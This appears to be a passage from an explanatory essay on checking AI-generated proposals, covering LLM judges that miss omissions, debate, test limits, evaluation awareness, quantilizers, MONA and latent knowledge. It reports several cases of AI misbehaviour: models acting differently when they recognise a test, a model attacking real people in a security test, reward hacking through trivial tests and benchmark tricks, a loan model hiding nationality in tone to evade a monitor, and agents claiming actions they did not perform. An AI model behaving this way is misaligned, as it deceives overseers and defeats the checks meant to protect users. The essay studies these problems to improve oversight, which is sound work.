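A critic can quote a false sentence but has nothing to quote when a sentence is missing. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters for AI systems that write up medical consultations. They made pairs of notes that were identical except that one had a fact removed, added or altered, and an AI judge scored each note against the consultation transcript. Across eight versions of the judge, the flawed note scored lower in 79–94% of pairs when a fact was added or altered, but in only 50–63% when a fact was removed (ties counted as half). Guessing would give 50%.

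It is easy to get a critic to report missing content, but harder to get it to flag the right documents. Most of the model's criticisms in Saunders and colleagues' work were about things a summary had left out. When Fox and colleagues told a judge to look for omissions and answer yes or no, it flagged about 40% of the notes with a missing fact, but also 32% of the complete ones. Rewording the instructions and taking several votes didn't help much.

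Splitting the question "Is anything missing?" into many smaller ones did help. The AI first lists the facts in the transcript, then checks whether each is in the note. One version of this method detected 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete ones. Another detected 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Suppose 100 of 1,000 notes lack an important fact. The first version would flag about 25 of those and 24 complete notes, while the second would flag about 37 of those and 56 complete notes. A doctor using the second version would catch more omissions, but most of the flagged notes would be complete.

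Confirming a reported omission can be difficult too. In *One note in three* (2026), a companion study of three commercial products, a panel checked possible errors in real notes and confirmed 24.6% of the suspected fabrications but only 6.1% of the suspected omissions. Some of the unconfirmed omissions may have been real, but a note can also leave out a fact for good reason, so deciding whether it should have been included takes judgement.

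Listing facts requires a source for the list. For a consultation, the source is the transcript. For the shop's program, a security specialist could list the protections it ought to have. For a plan to enter a foreign market, there may be no complete list of what the plan should mention, so a critic could approve every sentence of a plan that ignores the main risk.

### Explanations that make people less critical

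An AI system can also comment on a proposal by explaining why it is right. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested how such explanations affect people who check an AI's answers. They showed 162 people AI-generated answers to questions about three news articles on endangered animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could check the answers against the full article, one had the three most relevant paragraphs, and one had an AI's explanation.

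| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per answer | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Verdicts that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Right answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers rejected (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 41% |

The last two rows follow from the two above them if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. People with explanations accepted nearly every right answer but caught far fewer wrong ones. These effects partly cancelled out, and the overall difference in accuracy between the groups was not statistically significant. For the shop owner, accepting a dangerous program is probably much worse than rejecting a good one. Someone who looked only at overall accuracy could miss this and conclude that explanations save time with little downside.

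The instructions for the explaining AI partly account for this result. Irons and colleagues told it to justify each answer, although it still sometimes said that a wrong answer was wrong. They told participants that a different AI would check the answer and say whether it seemed correct. Participants therefore mistook something close to an advocate for a critic. The study doesn't show that critiques have the same effect, but it is a reason to give people the relevant passage as well as an AI's opinion.

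### Debate before a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a setup in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and each can win only if the other loses. This gives one side a reason to point out a real flaw and the other a reason to expose a false accusation.

Suppose one AI system wrote the shop's payment program and a second claims that one of its functions returns the wrong price. The first goes through the calculation step by step. The second disputes one step, saying that a standard component behaves differently. The first cites the component's manual, and the second replies that the shop runs an older version. The owner can settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without reading the program. Irving and his co-authors proved that, if the debaters have unlimited computing power, a judge with very little can in principle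 decide questions as hard as those in PSPACE.

Experiments have had mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to only 57.6% after it. On related topics, the rise was smaller and not statistically significant.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested AI judges on stronger models' programs and answers to logic puzzles. They compared debate with a procedure in which the stronger model defended its answer unopposed. Debate helped in three of five pairings of models, where judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often with debate and rejected right ones about as often under either procedure.

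In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Those judges also checked much less themselves once a critic joined in, and treated its opinion as testimony to summarise. With only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues can't separate these two causes from general differences in ability. But the result suggests that owners should find out whether a critic is better than they are at finding flaws, and should test the flaws it reports. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement.

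### Flaws that nobody can locate

Debate works in the payment program example because the second system can point out the mistake. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported that dishonest human debaters arguing about physics problems could often prevent this by building a long argument for a false answer. Both sides knew the argument contained a mistake, but neither could find it. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated-argument problem.

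*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses prime numbers to illustrate this problem. A computer can quickly establish that a very large number is not prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater can still claim that the number is prime, divide the smaller numbers into ranges, and assert that none of the ranges contains a factor. At least one of these assertions must be false, but the honest debater would have to find a factor to show which one, and that could take longer than anyone can wait.

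If the judge rejects any argument that the other side says has a mistake somewhere, a dishonest debater can defeat a sound argument just by claiming it has one. Checking a few steps at random doesn't help much either, because it can easily miss a single mistake in a long argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules so that the critic doesn't have to find the mistake:

1. One AI system, the prover, splits its claim into a few smaller claims.
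2. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. The prover picks one of the claims and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process with that claim until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

The prover's reward grows with the size of the error it correctly identifies in the estimator's probabilities. Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true one, where the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points, and if the same thing happens in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point. The prover therefore gains very little by hiding a mistake from everyone, including itself. The paper proves that an estimator with computing power comparable to the prover's can keep the prover's gains small in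 this way, on average.

An honest prover wins only under two further assumptions. It must be able to answer every smaller claim in its argument, and the argument must be stable. Stability means that if each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability

ρ × ε

of being wrong, for some small number ρ. If two thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, for example, the claim that most studies support the drug has a ρ of 4. Overturning it would take mistakes in a quarter of the favourable studies.

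Many arguments about safety are less stable. "This program is secure because each of its q parts is secure" fails if any part is insecure, so ρ is as large as q. The proof guarantees much less work than checking the whole argument only if ρ is much smaller than q. Its limit on the estimator's work also contains a factor of 2^(3q), which is 64 for two claims per round and about a billion for ten, so each round can contain only a few claims.

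If an honest prover can't find a stable argument, the rules reject its claim even if it is true. This keeps false arguments from winning but doesn't solve the original problem of telling a sound, delicate argument from a false one that looks like it. The proof first used a definition of stability that didn't work. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found the mistake and corrected it.

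### Blind spots shared by critic and generator

If a generator left ten flaws in a program and would recognise only six of them on a second look, a copy of it acting as critic will find at most six. Running the critic again may not help. Litvak ran the general-purpose models three times on each paper, and the extra runs found no new errors.

A model can still be a useful critic of its own work, because recognising a mistake is often easier than avoiding it. Saunders and colleagues found that as models grew, their summaries became harder to criticise, but their ability to criticise those summaries improved faster. However, models picked out better summaries more accurately with yes-or-no judgements than with written criticisms. They apparently had information about flaws that their criticisms left out, so a person who read only the criticisms would miss it. This gap showed no sign of closing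 as models grew.

Using a different company's model helps, as the total of 93 errors shows, but all the models share some blind spots. Seven out of 100 errors escaped all eleven systems in Litvak's results. If the systems had missed errors independently, each at its own rate, a given error would have escaped all of them about once in 6,500 times. Independence was unlikely, though, because some errors are harder than others and several of the systems were versions of the same model. Fox and colleagues found a similar gap between additions and omissions when they replaced their GPT judge with one from Google's Gemini family.

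Shared blind spots can also make critics look better than they are. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) used a stronger model, GPT-5.4, to assess eight other models. GPT-5.4 agreed with 88–96% of their verdicts on other answers, even though it marked between 16% and 99% of their own answers correct, depending on the model. This supports the idea that criticising is easier than answering. But if a critic and GPT-5.4 both missed the same mistake, the study would have counted that as a success.

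Giving a critic different information may help more than using a different model. Skepthical has to open the papers that an article cites, and it caught 46.7% of the false citations in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 26.7%. Claude Code could have opened the papers but never did. Opening them gave no advantage in machine learning, where the models seemed to have learned the literature already.

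For the same reason, the second-best critic isn't necessarily the best one to add. Refine.ink came sixth in Litvak's results, but it caught more of the flaws the top system missed than any other system did. An owner could choose a second critic by planting a few flaws in a program, seeing which ones the first critic misses, and testing the other critics on those, though this reveals only the blind spots that somebody thought to test.

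## Tests and simulations of what a proposal would do

Someone who runs a program can see what it does without understanding why, whereas a critic judges it by its text. The shop owner could time the program on a million records, and place one order that uses both a discount and a refund to see whether the two clash.

A test or simulation covers only the inputs that somebody tried. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) points out that software tests treat a program as a black box and are less comprehensive than proof checkers. If a program runs commands hidden in uploaded files, someone reading the code can see the line that does it, but a tester will notice nothing unless one of the test files contains a command.

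Some faults don't show up in any test of the current program. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an AI had to route all of a program's warnings through one new function. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of a long warning through the function and wrote the other lines straight to the error output. Users see the same text either way. But if a programmer later changes the function to save warnings in a file, only the first line of that warning will be saved.

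What people can learn from a test also depends on what it records. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Veritas* that an AI agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without doing so, and that only the database shows whether the booking was cancelled.

### What a thousand clean trials leave open

Suppose a program fails in a share p of uses, and each use is independent of the others. The chance that n trials all go well is

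(1 − p)ⁿ

If a proposal passes n trials without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate, at 95% confidence, is the rate at which n clean trials would have a 5% chance of happening. For large n, this limit is very close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering the limit to one failure in a million takes about 3 million clean trials.

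The rule gives an upper limit, so a program with 1,000 clean trials may never fail. It also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Testing a program on a thousand files from ordinary customers shows almost nothing about how it will handle a file from an attacker, who will look for an input that causes a failure. And if the program always treats the same file the same way, testing it on that file a thousand times counts as one trial.

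Choosing among proposals weakens the evidence further. If an AI system offers ten programs that each fail 0.3% of the time, any one of them has about a 5% chance of completing 1,000 trials without a failure, but there is a 40% chance that at least one of the ten will. An owner who picks a program because it had no failures and then applies the rule of three will be too confident.

### The ceiling on repeated sampling

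Wrong programs sometimes pass a test. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed that these false passes limit what anyone can achieve by generating proposals until one passes, however many they generate.

Suppose 10% of proposals are correct and all of these pass a test, but 5% of the wrong ones pass too. Of 1,000 proposals, 100 correct ones and 45 wrong ones pass, so only 69% of those that pass are correct. The share is the same with 10,000 proposals.

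Iyengar gives an exact formula for somebody who draws N proposals and picks one at random from those that pass. If a is the chance that a proposal is correct and passes, and s is the chance that it passes, the chance of ending up with a correct one is

(a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The term in brackets is the chance that at least one proposal passes. It rises towards 1, so the whole expression can't exceed a/s. In the example, a is 0.1 and s is 0.145.

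| Proposals drawn | Ends with a correct one | Ends with a wrong one | Nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 4.5% | 85.5% |
| 5 | 37.5% | 16.9% | 45.7% |
| 20 | 66.0% | 29.7% | 4.4% |
| 100 | 69.0% | 31.0% | 0.0% |

A stricter test raises the ceiling. If only 1% of wrong proposals passed, the ceiling would be 92%. A test that also fails correct proposals lowers it. If half of the correct ones failed, only 53% of the proposals that pass would be correct. A proof checker that never accepts a false proof has a ceiling of 100% however many good proofs it rejects, though the user has to draw more proofs to make up for the rejected ones.

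Rejecting good proposals does the most harm when there are no others to use instead. Iyengar studied an AI agent that repaired faults in real software, with another AI system filtering its repairs. When the agent had only one attempt at each fault, the filter reduced the share of faults the agent repaired from 32.5% to 25.1%.

Stroebl and colleagues measured the ceiling on two sets of simple tasks. They chose programs using the original tests for those tasks, then checked the chosen programs with a much larger set of tests. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. For some of the weaker models, the ceiling was lower than the accuracy GPT-4o reached in a single attempt, so no number of attempts would have let them catch up. Iyengar found that a strong model's wrong programs are more likely to pass. Both findings can be true because a strong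 model writes far fewer wrong programs.

They also assigned a penalty to wrong programs. Even with no penalty for extra attempts, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, and for a weak model it could be zero. An invented example shows why. Suppose half of the tasks are easy, with 50% of proposals correct, and half are hard, with 1% correct. In both groups, 5% of wrong proposals pass the tests. A program that passes is correct 95% of the time on an easy task but only 17% of the time on a hard one. The first few attempts solve most of the easy tasks, and after that nearly all new passing programs are for hard tasks. If the penalty for a wrong program equals the value of a correct one, the best policy is to give up after four attempts.

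For every model, the wrong programs that passed the tests followed instructions about naming, comments and length, which the tests didn't measure, less well than the correct programs did. Untidy code is therefore some reason to suspect a bug in a program that passes its tests.

### Faults in a widely used test

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks that AI companies used for over a year to measure how well their models write software. Each task is a real problem report from an open-source project, and a model succeeds if its code change passes tests hidden from the model. Three software engineers reviewed every task before OpenAI published the set in 2024.

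OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a new audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, mostly tests that correct solutions would fail:

- In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. In one, they looked for a function called get_annotation, a name that the task description never mentioned.
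- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't ask for.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

OpenAI audited tasks that a strong model had trouble with, so the rate of faulty tasks among all 500 is probably lower. But the faulty tasks it found already make up 16% of the full set.

Some tests had the opposite fault and could accept wrong solutions. Zhang and colleagues cite an audit that found such tests in 26 of the 500 tasks. They also cite a trick that scored 100% without solving any task, which worked because the AI's changes could alter the environment in which the tests ran.

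Models had also seen some of the answers. The tasks came from public projects, and every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for certain tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible from the description alone. In one, its reasoning mentioned a setting that the tests required but the description left out. It knew about the setting from the project's release notes. Scores on these tasks therefore partly measured memory, and OpenAI stopped reporting them.

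If experts have this much trouble writing tests, a shop owner will probably need help. Zhang and colleagues had AI agents write tests from a task description, without seeing a solution, and compared the tests' verdicts with official verdicts they had checked. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their system scored 0.79 on customer-service tasks and 0.72 on SWE-bench Verified, but they had used both kinds of task to design it. It scored 0.47 and 0.55 on two sets of tasks they hadn't used. When the AI-written tests were wrong, they had usually failed a correct solution. For an owner who can ask for more programs, that is less dangerous than passing an incorrect one.

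### What a maintainer would accept

A program can pass every test and still be one that no careful programmer would want. The AI company Cognition therefore asked more than 20 developers who run open-source projects to write tasks and grading criteria based on what they would merge, meaning accept into their own code. They spent over 40 hours on each task. Lu and colleagues describe how the resulting benchmark, FrontierCode, combines several kinds of check:

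1. Ordinary tests check whether the change works and whether it breaks anything else.
2. The AI's own tests have to fail on the old, faulty code. A test that passes there doesn't detect the fault.
3. Automatic limits check that the AI changed only what it needed to.
4. A language model compares the code with the maintainer's written criteria, such as readability.

Some criteria are compulsory, and a solution that fails any of them scores zero. The others affect how high a passing solution scores.

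Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version in October. It puts more weight on thoroughness, or meeting requirements that a good programmer would infer without being told. For instance, if the task describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a similar part, the AI should fix both.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
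| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% |

SWE-2 scored less than five points behind Claude Opus 5.5 on the older version of the test, but more than 21 points behind on the newer one. Two generators that score similarly on one test can differ greatly in ways that test doesn't measure.

Maintainers also miss things. While checking the tasks, an AI agent found a security flaw in code that a project had already accepted, and Cognition reported it to the maintainers. Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project had adopted in 80% of the tasks.

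Ordinary tests also reveal the least about security. Wu and colleagues tested six coding agents, and for each one, at most about a third of the programs that passed the functional tests also withstood the attacks. Finding these security holes by testing requires someone who knows what to attack.

### Simulators and their errors

The owner can test a program by running it a thousand times on a spare computer, but can't test a price increase on the shop's customers that way. A simulator, a model of how the world would respond, makes repeated trials easy. But the owner may not see everything that matters about the simulator, such as its assumptions about competitors or which customers it leaves out.

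Let d be the largest difference, over all possible events, between the probability of an event in the simulator and its probability in reality, if the owner carried out this proposal. Then

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + d

After 1,000 simulated runs without a failure, the failure rate in the simulator could still be as high as 0.3%. If the real rate could exceed the simulated rate by up to 2 percentage points, it could be as high as 2.3%. A million more runs without a failure would nearly eliminate the 0.3% but would not reduce the 2-point difference. If the simulator doesn't model bank outages, no number of runs will show what an outage does to the payment system.

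Small errors can also build up over a long simulation. If sales are flat but the simulator has them growing by 1% a week, it will overestimate them by 68% after a year.

The value of d depends on the proposal. A simulator may have been accurate when tested on ordinary prices, but a generator that searches for the price plan with the highest simulated profit may find one that the simulator gets badly wrong. Banks did something similar when they designed securities to exploit errors in rating models.

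The owner can check a simulator by having it predict the results of past decisions, or by running a small trial, like El and Zou's comparison of their simulated customers with real people. For example, the owner could raise the price of a few products for a month. This would show how customers react to those prices, but not necessarily how competitors would react to a change across the whole shop, because they might ignore a change to a few products.

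### AI systems that recognise a test

Sometimes the proposal is itself an AI system, such as an agent that would answer the shop's customers, and it may behave differently in a test because it recognises the test. Suppose the agent recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. If it passes all 1,000 tests, only about 100 of them are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. By the rule of three, its failure rate in real use could therefore be as high as 3%, not 0.3%. It could be higher still if the tests it doesn't recognise differ from real use.

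Recent models give reason to worry about this. Anthropic had a judge review records of its safety tests on Claude Mythos 5.2, using tools that examine a model's internal workings. In 43% of the records, the judge found that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this appeared to influence a choice it made. For three other recent Claude models, the figure was between 32% and 36%. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic barely estimates whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without those estimates, readers can't tell how far to adjust the test results.

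The effect can make a model look worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable situations in real use, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the purpose of the test changed its performance substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

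peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, describes a small experiment that fits this pattern. The researcher gave models a task with a tempting shortcut that counted as cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 took it 34% of the time, but only 7% of the time when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The line told the model roughly what the test measured as well as that it was a test, which may be why it had an effect. The researcher calls the result tentative, and it comes from a single task.

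A model can also mistake reality for a test. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people uninvolved in the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise testers not to dismiss bad behaviour just because the model seemed to think nothing was real.

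Monitoring an AI system after its release could make up for some of the weakness of tests. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

### Choosing and training on test results

Picking the program that does best on a speed test improves speed, but it changes security only to the extent that security is correlated with speed. If developers train the generator on the speed test, the generator can also learn to put less effort into attributes that nobody tests.

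In the ten-unit model of a generator's effort, suppose the program's value is now √polish + √speed + √security. Raters give polish its full weight, but speed and security only 0.3 of theirs. The developer then adds a test that gives speed its full weight.

| | Polish | Speed | Security | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the speed test | 8.47 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 4.66 |
| After the speed test | 4.78 | 4.78 | 0.43 | 5.03 |

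The test makes the program better overall, but effort on security falls by 44%, even though raters judge security the same way as before. Most of the added effort on speed comes from polish, which had more effort to begin with. The change could still be bad for a shop that can't survive a break-in.

Effort doesn't have to move like this if the training teaches something general. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that training SWE-2 from an existing model, Kimi K3, raised the score on FrontierCode 1.1 by 5.8 points. On FrontierCode 2.0, which came out the following month, SWE-2 beats Kimi K3 by 6.2 points, so the gain carried over to new and harder tasks. However, Cognition made the model and both tests, and the tests use similar methods. An outside test of something FrontierCode doesn't cover would be more informative.

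### Known tests and tests kept for an audit

To check whether an improvement is real, a developer can keep some tests out of training and selection and use them only for an audit. Stroebl and colleagues' work shows why this is necessary. They selected only programs that passed all the original tests, so they could see a difference between a weak model's programs and a strong model's only by running a larger set of tests.

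| | Test used for training or selection | Test kept for an audit |
|---|---|---|
| What it is good for | Improving the generator or picking a proposal | Estimating how good the result is |
| What else could explain a high score | Memorised answers, or faults in the test that the generator has learned to exploit | A leak, or tests too similar to the known ones |
| What to do after a failure | Train again, or pick another proposal | Investigate, and write new tests before the next audit |

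Hiding a test from an AI system while it works isn't enough. Models never saw the SWE-bench Verified tests during a task, but they had seen some of the problems and solutions in training. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a benchmark that also grades solutions on held-out tests. Cognition keeps that benchmark's tasks private as well, so that other companies' models are less likely to learn them.

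Keeping tests private makes their faults harder to find. Outsiders discovered many of the problems in SWE-bench Verified because they could read the tests. A developer could let a few outside experts examine private tests in confidence, then publish each set after retiring it.

An audit also becomes less informative if the developer acts on its results. When a company rejects one generator after another until one passes, it is selecting for generators that pass the audit, so a pass is weaker evidence that the generator is sound. Reporting only "pass" or "fail" slows this loss because the developer learns less about how to pass, but it also makes the fault harder to fix.

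The shop owner can run a small audit with a security specialist. The specialist prepares a few hostile files and hides them from the AI system. The owner chooses a program using ordinary files, and the specialist then runs the hostile files on the chosen program only. If it fails and the owner asks for a repair, the specialist should test the repaired program with different files, since the AI system may have fixed only the faults the first files exposed.

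## Changing the generator or limiting its search

If the security specialist never thinks of a certain kind of attack, an audit won't show whether the shop's program withstands it, and the owner depends on the generator for that protection. Other ways to reduce the risk are to search less hard for what looks good, reward the generator differently, train it to report what it knows, or let it decide less.

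### Taking the first acceptable option

Armstrong proposed searching less thoroughly to avoid siren worlds and marketing worlds, which look better on inspection than they are. His method was to choose at random among the options that people judge acceptable. A reader suggested taking the first acceptable option, and Armstrong thought this was better than looking for the best one in a limited sample.

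Suppose one program in ten passes the owner's checks, and one in 100,000 is a sham that looks better than any genuine program. An owner who takes the first program that passes gets a sham about once in 10,000 times. If an AI system searches many programs and returns the best-looking one, the chance of a sham is 1% with 1,000 programs, 63% with 100,000 and almost 100% with a million.

Limiting the search makes the owner give up the best programs along with the shams. Armstrong guessed that people might have to search a trillion possible worlds to find a really good one, but a search that large could also find a marketing world. He suggested comparing only the futures that follow from, say, 25 yes-or-no decisions that people already consider important. That leaves about 33 million futures, which are more likely than random ones to include something good. The plan fails if one of the decisions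 is to switch on an AI system that optimises for passing inspection.

Stopping early doesn't remove ordinary faults. If 30% of the programs that pass have a security hole, the first one to pass has a 30% chance of having one. Stopping early also can't undo a search that took place during training. A generator that has learned to produce polished, fragile programs will offer one as its first proposal.

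### Quantilizers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed the quantilizer, a version of limited search with a mathematical guarantee. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of options, such as the programs that careful human programmers would write. It ranks the options by a score and picks at random from the top fraction q.

Suppose the base is 1,000 programs, and one of them has a flaw that would cost the shop $100,000. Picking at random from all of them costs $100 on average. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the 100 best-looking programs. At worst, the flawed program is among those 100 and has a 1 in 100 chance of being picked, so the average cost is $1,000. Picking the best-looking program could cost $100,000 every time.

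In general, no program becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base. If the hidden harm is never negative, then

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of a random pick from the base

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarises Taylor's results, adds that quantilizing is the optimal strategy among those that limit harm in this way.

An owner who picks the best of k independent proposals automatically gets a similar guarantee. The owner can choose a program only if the generator proposes it, so the chance of choosing any given program is at most k times the chance that it appears in a single proposal. The average harm from choosing the best-looking of ten programs is therefore at most ten times the generator's average harm. Training the generator has no such limit, because it can make a rare kind of program common.

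The guarantee depends on how safe the base already is. Ten times a tiny risk may be acceptable, but even the best coding agent that Wu and colleagues tested wrote secure, working code on only about a quarter of the tasks. Ten times that agent's failure rate is more than 100%, so the bound rules out nothing when that agent is the base.

The guarantee also depends on the condition that hidden harm is never negative. Suppose 90% of programs have a hidden benefit of $10 and the best-looking 10% have a hidden cost of $90. The hidden effects average zero across the base, but a quantilizer with q = 0.1 loses $90 every time. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) extends the guarantee to cases where the score can miss benefits as well as harms, as long as the benefits have a known limit. If they have no limit, there is no guarantee.

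Carey tested quantilizers on three simple games in which the score given to the AI differed from what the designer wanted. In one, a simulated hopper got a reward for leaning forward. An AI trained to maximise that reward leaned forward and fell over, while quantilizers based on human play hopped better. Quantilizers beat the score-maximisers in all three games. But only the most selective one (q = 0.01) clearly beat plain imitation of the human players, and only in the hopping game. In the other two, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

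That is a weak case for quantilizing when imitation is available. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* reaches a similar conclusion about language models. A developer could ask a model how a good person would do a task, sample many answers and return one of the best. With few samples, this method is about as safe as the people the model imitates and not much more capable, but taking many makes it more likely to produce an answer that no ordinary person would give, which may be brilliant or dangerous. A commenter replied that quantilizers were meant to be safer than systems that maximise a score, not safer than imitation.

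Repetition weakens the guarantee too. If a quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes ten choices in a row, each choice can be up to ten times as likely as under the base distribution, so a particular harmful sequence can become up to 10 billion times as likely. Applying the limit to whole plans avoids this, but that requires a trustworthy base distribution over them.

### Rewarding foreseeable merit

An AI system can cause harm through a series of steps that each look fine. Ordinary reinforcement learning can encourage this, because it credits every step with the rewards that come later, whether or not anyone understands how the step led to them.

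Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a different reward. (The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".) The two methods credit a step as follows:

- Ordinary reinforcement learning: its immediate reward plus the rewards that actually follow.
- MONA: its immediate reward plus an overseer's forecast of how useful it will be.

Under MONA, a step that sets up a later trick gets no extra reward unless the overseer thinks the step is a good idea. The overseer doesn't have to detect the trick.

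In one experiment with MONA, a model first wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. The overseer checked that the tests were correct but not that they were thorough. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to repeat one trivial test ten times. For a sorting task, it tested only a list that was already in order and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list.

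Another experiment shows the effect on performance. A model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it from the rewritten version alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the rewarded decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and their nationality 100% of the time. A rewarded decision earned 1 point and any other lost 1, so the best possible average without using nationality was

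0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored above 0.4, although a monitor found almost no mention of nationality in the rewritten applications. The model had learned to describe English applicants' finances more negatively than Welsh applicants', and it used the tone to decide. When the researchers switched the nationalities and left everything else alone, the model's score fell sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and switching the nationalities did not change its score.

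The monitor may not have taught the first model to hide its reasoning. The researchers once accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality, and it still encoded nationality in the tone. They think the model was reluctant to mention nationality even before this training.

In the loan experiment, the model lost only points that the researchers didn't want it to earn. In other cases it would lose useful performance, because an overseer won't reward a good move that looks like a mistake. When the Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of its best moves looked like a blunder to top players. Because of this drawback, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 and proposed it for much more capable ones. Even then, developers may be slow to adopt it, because if they can't see any multi-step cheating, they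 have little evidence that accepting a lower score prevents it.

MONA's main limitation is that it does not address harm done in a single step. If the model writes a security hole in one step and the overseer doesn't recognise it, the overseer will still approve it. Smaller steps are easier to judge, but they limit what the model can learn to plan.

The overseer also must not look at results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the loan decisions of a fixed copy of the model, the model being trained learned to influence that copy through the tone of its summaries, and the cheating came back.

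The third MONA experiment was a small grid game in which the AI pushes a box into a hole. A camera ends the game after the first box, but the AI can block the camera and push in a second box for more reward. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) compared the original results with those from a less reliable overseer, a model that had learned from examples to predict good and bad behaviour.

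| Training | Cheats | Does the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with an ideal overseer | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with a learned overseer, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence about safety, because an AI that rarely manages to push in one box has little chance to push in two. That run also lasted only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. Longer runs might bring back the missing ability, the cheating, or both.

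### Asking the generator what it knows

The AI system that wrote a program may have information that the owner lacks about a hole in the program. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to train an AI system to report the information it has even when its developers can't check the answer.

The obvious method is to ask the model questions that people can answer and reward it for correct answers. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes two kinds of system that this might produce. It could produce either a "direct translator", which reports what the model itself represents as true, or a "human simulator", which reports what a person would conclude from the evidence a person can see. If a program shows the correct list, both will say so, and training on questions like this gives both the full reward. If the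 program has a security hole that no rater would notice, the direct translator reports the hole, while the human simulator reports that the program is safe.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove two results. The first covers raters whose mistakes the system can learn to predict. Suppose they mark 1,000 answers and are predictably wrong about 50. A system that knows and reports the truth scores 950, while one that predicts the raters' marks (a simulator) scores 1,000. Any system that earns the highest possible reward must therefore be a simulator.

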